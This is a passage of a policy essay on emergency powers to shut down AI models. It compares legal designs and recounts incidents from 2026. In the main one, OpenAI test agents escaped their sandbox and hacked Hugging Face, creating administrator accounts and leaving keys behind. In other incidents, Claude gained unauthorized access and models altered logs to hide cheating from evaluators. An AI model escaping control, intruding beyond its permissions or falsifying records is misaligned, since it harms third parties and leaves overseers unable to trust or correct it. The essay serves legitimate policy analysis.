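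The British trigger could be abused in a different way, because the minister would need only reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to an attack. An intruder who made an ordinary break-in look like the work of an AI might get the minister to close a data centre that the intruder could not have taken down alone. Politicians can be quick to blame AI. On 30 November, Burnham said that the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system, suggested that AI tools had enabled it, although the investigation was still going on.

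A vaguer law would be no safer. Article 48 was so broad that Hitler's government did not need an incident that matched a definition. It could use the Reichstag fire, which the Prussian press service presented as the start of a Communist uprising. A government with no standing emergency power could exploit an incident in the same way and then ask a frightened parliament for a new law.

A precise trigger at least gives a court something to check the facts against. The objection is therefore strongest when a trigger is easy to meet and the official who wants to use the power is the only judge of whether it has been met. The American bill comes close to this, since the Secretary makes the finding and a developer can contest it only afterwards, in court.

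### How far the Reichstag comparison goes

The people who draft an AI power in 2026 cannot know who will hold it in 2030, and opponents of advance powers can point to February 1933 as a warning. Governments defending the republic had created most of the legal tools used that month, including the clause that suspended basic rights. The closest parallel to a law kept ready is the "drawer decree", which Papen's government wrote and Hitler's put into force.

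The targets of such powers can also change. German officials used the Reichstag fire decree, which was issued against Communist violence, against opponents of vaccination. Future officials could likewise use a power to stop AI systems that pursue "unintended" goals against a model whose answers a minister dislikes.

The comparison is weaker as evidence that the template made a difference. Hitler wanted a reckoning with the Communists regardless of the law, and Göring's police had begun the arrests before anyone wrote the new decree. Without the template, Frick's officials would have needed some more hours, perhaps a day, to draft it. A statute limiting Article 48 might have mattered more, at least until the Enabling Act. This counts against broad powers but gives legislatures no reason to avoid passing narrow ones early.

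The decree mainly targeted people, while the Kill Switch Act, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes it, would place duties on the developers of the most powerful AI systems. A Communist official jailed in Berlin in March 1933 had no right to see a lawyer, whereas a company that receives a shutdown order loses money but can hire lawyers.

The difference is smaller for the press, because the 1933 decree also restricted newspaper publishers. People now use AI models to write, do research and ask about politics, so a government that shuts a model down takes something from its users as well as its owner. In June, one letter was enough to take two models away from every customer worldwide within hours.

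American courts were also still working in 2026, and one ruled against the president. But Lin's decision came about five months after the designation. The June order lasted only several weeks, and it ended because the government chose to lift it.

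## Proposals between the two

The June order against Anthropic troubles both supporters and opponents of emergency powers over AI, because Congress had neither given officials a clear power nor set limits on one. Lawyers, think tanks and one AI company have proposed ways for a government to act quickly without holding a broad standing power.

### Draft now, enact later

Drafting a law without enacting it is the most modest of these compromises. The power does not exist until the legislature passes the law, so nobody can misuse it before then.

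Britain has tried drafting emergency law in advance for pandemics. After Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal for a flu outbreak, officials drew up a Pandemic Flu Bill. The draft of 21 January 2020, ten days before Britain confirmed its first Covid-19 cases, still had a placeholder for the responsible minister's name (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill*, 2020).

Officials then adapted the flu bill for Covid, asking each department what else it might need in a bad outbreak. A paper released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) called the resulting list "maximalist" and told departments to use existing powers where they could. In a February submission released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), officials warned that Scotland and Northern Ireland might not finish drafting their clauses in time.

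By 9 March the new bill's contents were almost settled. In *Covid-19*, a Cabinet Secretariat paper, Hammond and Sweeney (2020) told ministers that the flu bill had "formed the basis" of the new one. The food department had asked for clauses that would let ministers demand information from food companies, which had been written for Operation Yellowhammer, the plan for leaving the EU without a deal. According to the paper, the health department could have changed pension rules for returning staff by regulation, but the required public consultation would have taken too long, so the change needed a new Act.

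According to the Health Foundation's *Coronavirus Act 2020*, the government introduced the bill on 19 March and it became law six days later, on 25 March. The House of Commons spent one day on it. Counting from the January draft, the process took 64 days.

Two years later the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee's *Coronavirus Act—Two Years On* (2022) recorded evidence from three experts on how the Act had worked. Jeff King, a law professor, thought it had been necessary. Among other things, it gave Scotland and Northern Ireland powers to make health regulations and provided the legal basis for the furlough scheme, which paid towards 11 million jobs. But Ruth Fox of the Hansard Society, which studies Parliament, had counted 565 sets of pandemic regulations, and ministers had made only 27 of them under the Coronavirus Act. Most of the rules that restricted daily life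 came from a 1984 public health Act.

The 1984 Act already let ministers restrict people's movements, so in 2020 the draft filled gaps in existing law. Britain has no comparable law for AI, so a draft AI bill would have to provide both the basic powers and the additional ones.

The flu bill's main fault was secrecy. According to the Law Gazette's report of the committee's findings, the government never published the bill and Parliament never examined it. Officials had years to think about the text, while the two Houses had three sitting days. The committee wanted the government to draft bills for future emergencies and show them to Parliament in advance. BIICL's *Final report of the Independent Commission on UK Public Health Emergency Powers* also discusses publishing such drafts. Ronan Cormacain, who drafted Covid regulations for Northern Ireland, suggested to the committee that officials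 prepare a "menu of powers", kept off the statute book, from which they could pick what a particular crisis required.

Publishing a draft would not solve the problem of time. Covid gave the government about two months' warning, which ministers cited as a reason the Civil Contingencies Act did not apply. An AI system spreading through hospital networks might leave them one night to respond. A draft also does not require anyone to install shutdown equipment, and it stays in the files for whoever governs next, as the "drawer decree" did in 1933.

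### Ask a judge first

Shortly after Politico published a draft AI bill, Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the bill in Congress. The bill would give judges alone the power to suspend an AI model. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to apply to the federal district court in Washington and show an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's control.

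Independent evaluators from a Commerce Department register could examine AI companies. An evaluator who found an imminent threat would have 72 hours to report it. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result.

The advantage of this design is that someone outside the executive weighs the evidence before a model is suspended. In June, officials would have had to explain to a judge why the jailbreak threatened more than 50 people, and to answer Anthropic's point that other public models could find the same weaknesses. The draft also bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model, which would close the export-control route that the Kill Switch Act leaves open. The June restrictions lasted until June 30, and customers got the models back the next day.

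Reporters pointed out that the thresholds in Anthropic's draft are high and that the company would itself be subject to the law. The American Kill Switch Act sets its thresholds at 10 deaths or $100 million. The thresholds are not quite comparable, because that bill counts harm already done, while Anthropic's draft would let a judge act on imminent harm. The draft could therefore apply sooner to a fast-moving cyberattack.

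Anthropic's draft is much weaker on loss of control. Suppose the engineers in the hospital example find the runaway copy on rented servers before any hospital loses its records or anyone is harmed, when a shutdown would be easiest. Under the Kill Switch Act, the copy's unauthorised access to its own weights could be enough to justify one. Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to convince a judge that more than 50 people were in imminent danger, with little evidence beyond the escape itself.

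The figures resemble those in California's SB-53, where they help define the catastrophic risks a developer must plan for. A threshold that suits a company's safety plan may be too high for deciding when to switch a system off. The draft would also override some state incident-reporting laws, possibly including California's 24-hour deadline for the most urgent cases.

### Act alone for a week, then win rising majorities

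Bruce Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, designed his scheme after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He expected further attacks, each followed by a panic and a new set of repressive laws that nobody would repeal. In *The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004), he accepts that governments will act in such a panic whatever civil libertarians say, and tries to make sure that the measures they take expire.

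Under Ackerman's proposal, the executive may act alone for one week, or for two if the legislature is not sitting. After that the emergency ends unless a simple majority extends it for two or three months. The next two-month extension requires 60 per cent of the vote, the one after that 70 per cent, and every later extension 80 per cent. Ackerman calls these rising thresholds the "supermajoritarian escalator".

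Suppose the hospitals lose their records on the night of Monday 1 February 2027, and the US government orders the model shut down at four the next morning. If Congress is sitting and the first extension lasts two months, the order runs as follows.

| Period in 2027 | What keeps the order in force | Votes needed if all 435 representatives vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 February | The executive's decision | None |
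| 9 February to 9 April | Simple majority | 218 |
| 9 April to 9 June | 60 per cent | 261 |
| 9 June to 9 August | 70 per cent | 305 |
| From 9 August, two months at a time | 80 per cent | 348 |

If a developer repairs the fault on day 70 (13 April), the Kill Switch Act gives it no set way to get the order lifted. Under Ackerman's rules, the order would lapse on 9 June unless 305 representatives voted to keep it.

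Ackerman expects the later votes to influence behaviour from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the power mildly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it in the first week, when opposing it would be dangerous for them, and withdraw their support later by saying that voting for it twice was enough. A president could not escape the rule by letting an order lapse and declaring a new emergency the next day, because the threshold for a new emergency starts where the old one stopped and comes down again in two-month steps.

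He also warns that a government has more reason to hide its mistakes as the number of votes it needs rises. He would therefore give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, and give those committees immediate access to all documents. In an AI incident, much of the evidence would belong to the developer, so the committees would need access to the company's records as well.

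Ackerman was thinking mainly of detention. Holding people without the usual evidence gets worse the longer it lasts, which is a good reason to make each extension harder. Losing access to an AI model is a less serious harm, and the danger may not fade. A copy of a model's weights is as usable after eight months as on the first day, yet 88 representatives could end the order from August onward by voting against it. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against that danger with a simple majority, and the escalator would give it a reason to do so.

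Whether a vote meets Ackerman's thresholds can depend on whether absent deputies are counted. The Enabling Act passed by 444 votes to 94, which is 82.5 per cent of the votes cast and would have cleared his highest step, but less than 69 per cent of all 647 seats.

Ackerman's critics replied in the same journal within months. Cole (2004) argued in *The Priority of Morality* that the scheme had a moral "blind spot", and Tribe and Gudridge (2004) objected in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution* to fashionable talk of leaving the Constitution behind in times of peril. Ackerman called his plan a "nonstarter" as an amendment to the US Constitution, but he thought Congress could enact much of it as an ordinary statute. It would replace the National Emergencies Act of 1976, which in his view had failed.

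### Act first and answer for it afterwards

Oren Gross, a law professor then at the University of Minnesota, would grant no emergency power. In *Chaos and Rules* (Gross, 2003), he argues that governments facing a grave threat do what they think necessary whatever the law says, and that if the law makes an exception for this, the exception outlasts the danger and spreads to ordinary cases. He would rather keep the prohibition and let officials break it.

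Under Gross's "Extra-Legal Measures model", an official who thinks an illegal act is necessary may carry it out, but must openly admit that it was illegal and explain why they did it. The public then decides, usually through its representatives, whether to ratify the act. A legislature can pass an act of indemnity, a prosecutor can decline to bring charges, or voters can re-elect the official. If the public refuses or does nothing, the official may face dismissal, a lawsuit or a criminal trial. The model's main safeguard is that nobody knows in advance how the public will decide, so an official will not take the risk lightly.

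His best example is George Little, an American naval captain who seized a ship on presidential instructions that went beyond what Congress had allowed. In 1804 the Supreme Court held that the instructions did not make the seizure legal and that Little had to pay damages. Three years later Congress reimbursed him, leaving the prohibition in place.

In an AI emergency, a British minister with no shutdown power might telephone a data centre, tell the operator to cut the power, and announce the same day that the instruction had no legal basis. Parliament would then decide whether to indemnify the minister or leave the operator's customers to sue. The next government would inherit no statute or template, which is an advantage for anyone worried about what became of the Weimar emergency decrees.

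Gross discusses two objections at length. One is that a democracy that abandons its principles to survive may have lost what it was trying to protect. The other comes from Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in a 1928 wiretapping case that the government teaches the whole people by its example. "Crime is contagious", he wrote, and a government that breaks the law breeds contempt for it. Gross replies that constantly stretching the law to cover emergencies damages it more than an occasional open breach.

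Some of Gross's own evidence weakens his theory. Officials rarely admit to breaking the law when a lawyer can find a legal argument for what they did. Abraham Lincoln at first told Congress that some of his Civil War measures might not be strictly legal and asked it to ratify them. He later argued that necessity had made them lawful, and presidents since have followed that argument. In June, the Commerce Department similarly relied on a doubtful reading of export law. Even Hitler's government had a decree signed. Officials also face less personal risk than the theory requires, since Gross concedes that the US government almost always pays when a court orders one of its officials to compensate someone.

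AI presents a further difficulty. In Gross's main example, a police officer tortures a suspect to find a bomb and needs nobody else's help. A minister cannot personally stop a model running in a private data centre. The centre's staff would have to obey an instruction that the minister admits is illegal, using equipment that no law had required them to install.

Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos, who teach law at Berkeley, would have courts judge emergency measures. Their article "Emergency Powers for Good" is about governments that use an emergency to make lasting changes, mostly in economic policy. Their test, which they restate in *Emergency Powers Beyond National Security*, is that a court should accept such a measure only if it has broad agreement across parties and institutions, does not fall disproportionately on vulnerable groups, and has a time limit.

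Chachko and Linos apply their test to three American cases. President Biden's cancellation of student loans and President Trump's border wall fail. President Bush's rescue of the car industry in 2008 passes, because the president-elect and the leaders of both parties supported it, even though Congress had not explicitly authorised it. Two writers at Americans for Prosperity, a libertarian advocacy group, called the consensus requirement "arbitrary and amorphous" and pointed out that fear can produce agreement. Chachko and Linos answer that the protection for vulnerable groups and the time limit are meant to guard against that kind of consensus.

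An AI shutdown order could meet the consensus requirement fairly easily, since the Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties. The rule on vulnerable groups would be harder to meet. It might, for instance, require officials to consider disabled people who depend on the model to read or communicate. As in most lawsuits, though, judges would consider these questions only after the shutdown.

### Prepare without a legislature

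Companies and international bodies can prepare for an AI emergency without waiting for a parliament. AI developers already make if-then commitments. The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of July 2025, for example, ties its safeguards to two sets of thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets extra protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may not be developed further or released. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese regulators should make if-then commitments compulsory.

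China has reasons to be receptive. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, and its emergency law has separate phases for prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues place the commitments in the prevention and monitoring phases, comparing them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. By that comparison, the commitments would be of little help once an incident is under way.

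A developer's commitment can take effect before an emergency, without an official having to declare one. The developer knows its model best and can stop a release based on a test result that would not satisfy a court. But outsiders have to trust the developer, which can rewrite its policy, as Anthropic did in February, or withhold its test results. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results.

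Some legislatures have begun to make these promises legal duties. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and New York will do the same from January. The EU's code of practice is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. The code asks companies to estimate when their models might pass the highest risk tier they have defined, so that the authorities have time to plan. Such rules hold a company to its own plan without giving a minister power over its models.

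Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, similarly recommends preparing international agreements in advance. Its example is the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. The amendment phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of refrigerant gases, and American officials had a full draft ready for years before countries agreed to it in 2016. For AI, governments would settle the scope, main duties and wording beforehand, and divide the text into parts that they could match to whatever crisis occurred. They would leave the hardest questions, such as enforcement and who pays, until they were ready to bring the agreement into force.

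International bodies could also prepare procedures that need no new treaty. Chatham House suggests that the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, extend its crisis arrangements to financial shocks caused by AI. The UN's technology office could write procedures for incidents that cross borders. Chatham House also proposes teams of experts from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already test models together, to help diagnose incidents as they happen.

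These proposals address the Cabinet Office's complaint that Britain cannot turn AI off alone, but they would not bind anyone quickly. Chatham House expects that binding global rules on autonomous systems are decades away at best, and that the UN's consensus meetings are too slow for an emergency. It therefore also wants governments to have domestic contingency powers to demand data and impose temporary restrictions, with predefined triggers and judicial limits. The Kigali Amendment dealt with gases that a few known industries produced, and governments had years to negotiate it. Countries competing to build the most capable AI may be less willing to accept a text that someone else has drafted.

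### The objections that remain

| Design | Objection it answers | Objection it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft now, enact later | Officials will start using an emergency power before there is an emergency | Harm may spread faster than a legislature can act |
| A judge's agreement first | Officials will use the power against a company they dislike | A high threshold may block action while an escaped model is still easy to stop |
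| Rising majorities | An order will outlast its emergency | A government can exaggerate an incident and act alone in the first week |
| Open illegality, then ratification | A later government will inherit the power or copy its wording | The equipment and the legal duty to obey will be missing |
| A cross-party test in court | One party will use an emergency to get what it could not pass | The court rules after the shutdown |
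| Commitments and ready-made agreements | A switch in one country does little about models elsewhere | Nobody can compel a developer or a state that refuses |

Several of these designs could be combined in a single law. A published draft could require a judge's agreement on the first night and increasingly large majorities afterwards. Gross's model could not be included, because its deterrent depends on the act being illegal.

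Britain's proposed amendment and the Kill Switch Act each contain a duty to install and test shutdown equipment and a power to order its use. A legislature could also separate them, enacting the duty now and keeping the power as a published draft. Officials would gain no authority over any model in the meantime, and the equipment would already work if the legislature later passed the power.

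## What can be known and done in the first hours of an AI incident

An official with the legal power and working equipment to shut down an AI model still has to know which model to shut down. Even if a legislature would be too slow, an official who acts in the first hours may be guessing. The incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 is a good test of how much can be known that early, because the company and the victim each published an account of what they knew and when.

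### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the other was a stronger research prototype that the company never meant to release. The models ran as many separate copies, called agents, which found weaknesses in the systems around the test, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents cooperated and some 700 of them took part in the attack (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

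Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's on-call staff to odd behaviour in a test. They investigate and let the test continue. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI takes a compromised server offline. It resumes this kind of testing on 7 July. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
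| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, which it has contained. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | New alerts at OpenAI point to the test. |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the test and links its own agents to the intrusion. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident. |
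| 23 July | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down the prototype and its close relatives. Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the prototype. |

Both companies acted as owners of their own systems and needed no legal power to do so. Hugging Face also reported the intrusion to the police but could not name a suspect. When it made the report, it did not yet know that OpenAI's models were responsible (Booth 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*).

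By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous AI system had run the whole attack, taking many thousands of separate actions over a weekend (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). It did not know which model had powered the system. It might have been a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed, or an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. A minister with a shutdown power would have had nobody to send an order to that day, and if the model was open-weight, an order to its developer would not have stopped it.

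The two companies found the answer by comparing records. On 20 July OpenAI's staff came across Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because it knew an intruder had taken them. Its investigation had also found the same outside account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. The companies had been in touch since 17 July, but about a different question.

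The July incident therefore gives little reason to think that governments lacked only the power to order a shutdown. OpenAI started cleaning up in the first hours of 20 July, apparently before the two companies had matched their evidence, and an order from Washington would not have sped this up. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident the next day, whereas the Kill Switch Act would have allowed fifteen days, until 4 August, to report it.

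The company lost far more time earlier. In late May, eight weeks before the disclosure, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June the on-call staff traced the alert to the right test and advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July the managers in charge of incident response did not understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. A duty to report incidents would not have helped on 27 June, because nobody at the company thought there was an incident to report.

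Supporters of emergency powers can fairly reply that July was an easy case, because the developer cooperated and the damage was limited. Booth adds that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have been much worse. A developer that disputed the evidence, or preferred to finish its test, might have kept going, and only a legal power would have stopped it. But that power would have become useful only on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began. If the same agents had been deleting hospital records, they would have done most of the harm before anyone could have signed an order.

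### What developers did next

OpenAI changed its rules within a month. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause for its latest models in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also described a new procedure in which the monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

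This reverses the decision of 27 June, when the staff looked for a reason to stop and did not find a good enough one. Under the new rule, they need a good reason to continue.

On 20 September an agent that should have had no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot while working on a search task. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), monitoring raised the alarm in 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours. Detection had previously taken weeks. If the alarm was one of the highest priority, the model ran for five times as long after it as the August rule allowed.

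OpenAI published its account five days later and again paused the training of its most advanced models. The escape was the first the company had reported since it tightened its security in August (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). OpenAI had resumed training by 24 October, after what Reuters describes as a security overhaul (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

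Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which its model Claude gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations on three separate occasions during testing (CBS News, *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing*). By 1 September it had paused some training. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if its safeguards were followed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that the pause, like OpenAI's, covered reinforcement learning.

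At the start of December, Anthropic delayed training its latest model by at least six weeks to make sure it met safety standards, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The delay was a precaution about a future model and not necessarily a response to a new escape.

The companies decided on each of these halts themselves. President Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The halts show that developers will sometimes stop costly work without an order. But the halts came after agents had already reached the outside world, and they covered only incidents that the companies knew about.

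Outsiders found some of the other incidents. In early September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Even for the July incident, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed details that OpenAI still had not disclosed five weeks later.

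Transluce, an independent research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. It also linked a failed attempt on a US Department of Education website to agents that appeared to be OpenAI's. OpenAI had confirmed neither finding when Kahn and Condon wrote, and the department found no sign of an effect on its website or databases. An official who read these findings in late September would have had a named suspect and evidence from credible researchers, but no proof.

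### How attribution goes wrong

Attribution means establishing what caused an incident and who, if anyone, was behind it. After a cyberattack, investigators compare the attacker's code with code from earlier attacks, trace the accounts and servers involved, and ask who had a motive. After a bombing, they look at the explosive, the device and the people who bought the parts. A careful attacker can fake some of this evidence, and governments sometimes settle on an answer before examining the evidence.

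On the morning of 11 March 2004, three days before Spain's general election, bombs on four commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. By early afternoon the interior minister, Ángel Acebes, had told the press that the government had no doubt the armed Basque separatist group ETA was responsible. The UN Security Council condemned the attack the same day in a resolution that blamed ETA.

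Suspecting ETA was reasonable at eight in the morning, since the group had been killing people in Spain for decades. The evidence soon pointed elsewhere. That day, police found a van containing detonators and a tape of Koran verses near the station where the bombers had boarded. Overnight they defused a bomb that had failed to explode, and its phone card led them to a shop run by a Moroccan. The government kept ETA as its main suspect until the evening of 13 March, about 60 hours after the explosions, when Acebes announced the first arrests. It lost the election the next day. In October 2007 a Spanish court convicted members of an Islamist cell and found no evidence that ETA had taken part.

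An Islamist attack would have drawn attention to the government's unpopular support for the war in Iraq, and critics accused ministers of misleading voters to avoid this. Ministers maintained that they had reported what they believed. Either way, they had a strong reason to prefer another explanation in the three days before the election.

In the other two cases the attackers left the false clues on purpose. On the night of 8 April 2015 hackers took the French broadcaster TV5Monde off the air and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts, calling themselves the "CyberCaliphate". Islamist gunmen had murdered staff of the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* three months earlier, so the claim was easy to believe, and prosecutors opened a terrorism investigation. Two months later the French press reported that investigators suspected a Russian group. The French government publicly blamed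 Russian military intelligence in April 2025.

Malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. The stadium's wireless network failed, the Games' website went down, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Within days, some security companies found similarities to code used by North Korean hackers, while others saw links to China. North and South Korean athletes had marched into the stadium together that evening, so publicly accusing the North could have done diplomatic damage.

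Fifteen days after the attack, American officials told the *Washington Post* anonymously that Russian military intelligence was behind it. After 27 days, the security company Kaspersky showed that the most convincing clue pointing to North Korea, a hidden record of the tools used to build the program, was a forgery. The US Justice Department charged six Russian officers in October 2020, 32 months after the attack.

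The victims of the two cyberattacks could act before they knew who had attacked them. They only needed to know which computers to disconnect, and that was a much smaller question. TV5Monde's staff cut off the infected machines and were broadcasting again within a day. The organisers in Pyeongchang rebuilt their systems overnight.

An AI incident makes attribution both easier and harder. A developer that keeps full records of what its agents did can identify them with more certainty than investigators usually have about a human intruder, and in July nobody was trying to frame anyone else. Even so, attribution took four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The records may also be unreliable. When OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs, it found that models had sometimes tried to erase or alter their own outputs and message logs to hide cheating from the evaluator. Hugging Face also had to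 separate real damage from decoy activity in a log of more than 17,000 events.

### What each measure requires officials to know

An emergency power usually covers several measures, and some need more evidence than others. The table ranks five by how much officials must know before they can reasonably use them.

| Measure | What officials must know first | Cost if they are wrong | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
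| Preserve records | That something serious may have happened, and who may hold traces of it | Storage and some staff time | Possible by 16 July |
| Compel information | Which companies could be involved | Staff time, and some risk to trade secrets | Possible by 16 July |
| Suspend one model | Which model, who runs it, and in what setting | Its users lose it | Possible on 20 July |
| Suspend a class of models | That other models share the fault | Many sectors lose their tools at once | No such evidence on 20 July |
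| Punish a person or a state | Who acted, and with what intent | Innocent people in prison, or a conflict with another country | Nobody had intended the attack |

Preserving records comes first because every later step depends on it. OpenAI could connect its agents to Hugging Face because it had kept the files from the outside account, and deleting them in a clean-up might have destroyed the evidence. The American bill would require a developer to preserve records only after the Secretary issues an order. A duty to keep them from the first sign of trouble could be justified on much weaker evidence than a shutdown and would be a small burden.

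A power to demand information from developers could have made the biggest difference in July. If an official had been able on 16 July to require every large developer to check its recent cyber tests against the accounts and server names in Hugging Face's records, OpenAI might have found the match that day, although its staff would have had to look in the right place. The official would not have had to accuse anyone. Reporting laws would have helped less, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

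Suspending one model is difficult because it may be running in many places. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack while customers were using the same model elsewhere. In the test, OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its products have. The company later measured how often a model tried to compromise the systems around it in this kind of test, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but if the measurement is roughly right, the proportionate order on 20 July was to stop the test and the prototype. An order naming only GPT-5.6 Sol would have cut off customers without stopping the stronger model that drove most of the attack.

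Stopping the right model may not end the incident either. In Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*, TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security firm Guardrail Technologies, supports a kill switch law in principle but warns that switching off an agent leaves its earlier work in place. This happened in July, when OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created. On 19 July, agents built on a different model found access keys the earlier agents had left behind and used them to get back in. Marlin also calls detection "the real bottleneck" and complains that nobody has settled who decides, how quickly, or what happens when a false alarm takes down something critical.

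Suspending a whole class of models is harder to justify, because the people fighting the incident may need one of them. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what it said would usually take days. An order suspending every model capable of hacking would have included GLM-5.2. But Anthropic's disclosure suggests that the underlying fault was not unique to OpenAI, so there could be a case for stopping one activity, such as cyber tests with the safeguards off, at all developers.

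Measures against an AI that has already spread around the world are much worse than any of these. In 2025 Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research institute, examined a worldwide internet shutdown, electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue one. He thought all three carried serious risks and none could be relied on to work. This strengthens the argument for acting while a runaway model is still on a few known machines, when officials will usually have the least evidence.

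Punishment comes last in the table because it needs the most evidence and is the hardest to undo. The Madrid, TV5Monde and Pyeongchang cases all show how long it takes to gather that evidence. In 1933 the German police made the arrests ten months before the court acquitted van der Lubbe's co-defendants.

### When to act without being sure

Officials who suspect that a model is causing harm but cannot prove it can stop it now, at the risk of stopping the wrong one, or wait for better evidence while the harm continues. A simple calculation shows when each choice is better.

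Let p be the probability that the suspected model is the cause. Let C be the cost of a mistaken stop, H the harm per hour while the cause keeps running, and T the number of hours until officials know the answer. If they stop the model at once, they lose C when they are wrong, so the expected loss is (1 − p) × C. If they wait, they suffer H × T when they were right to suspect it, so the expected loss is p × H × T. Stopping at once is better when the second figure is larger than the first, which works out as:

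p > C / (C + H × T)

For illustration, C is $40 million and H is $5 million. Nobody has measured either for a real AI shutdown.

| Hours until officials know (T) | Harm from waiting (H × T) | Stop at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $10 million | 80% |
| 8 | $40 million | 50% |
| 24 | $120 million | 25% |
| 96 | $480 million | about 8% |

Suppose that hospitals are losing their records and engineers put the chance that a particular model is responsible at 40 per cent. Stopping the model would cost $40 million if it is not responsible, so the expected cost of a mistaken stop is 0.6 × $40 million, or $24 million. If the model is responsible, leaving it running does $5 million of damage an hour. If the engineers need 24 hours to find out, the expected cost of waiting is 0.4 × $120 million, or $48 million, and officials should stop the model now. If the engineers have the same evidence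 but need only two hours, the expected cost of waiting is $4 million, and officials should wait.

This partly supports the case for emergency powers. When officials must wait days for an answer, as they did in July, they may be right to act on a suspicion that is probably wrong. In such cases, a law that demands proof before anyone may stop a model would do more harm than it prevents. A law that requires only "reasonable grounds to believe" would suit them better, though neither standard varies with the length of the wait.

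The calculation also supports the critics. The first two measures in the ranking, preserving records and compelling answers, reduce T. If they cut the wait from 24 hours to eight, the threshold for stopping a model rises from 25 to 50 per cent, and officials have less excuse for acting on weak evidence. A government that can shut down a model but has no way to get information will have to use that power more often, and will more often be wrong.

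Preparation can also reduce C, the cost of a mistaken order. If a developer can slow a model down, or move hospitals to an earlier version instead of cutting them off, a mistaken order might cost $10 million instead of $40 million. With a 24-hour wait, the threshold falls from 25 to about 8 per cent. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes sense because pausing a research run delays the company's own work and hurts few people outside it, so staff can reasonably stop on almost any serious alarm. The same rule would be reckless for a model that thousands of hospitals use.

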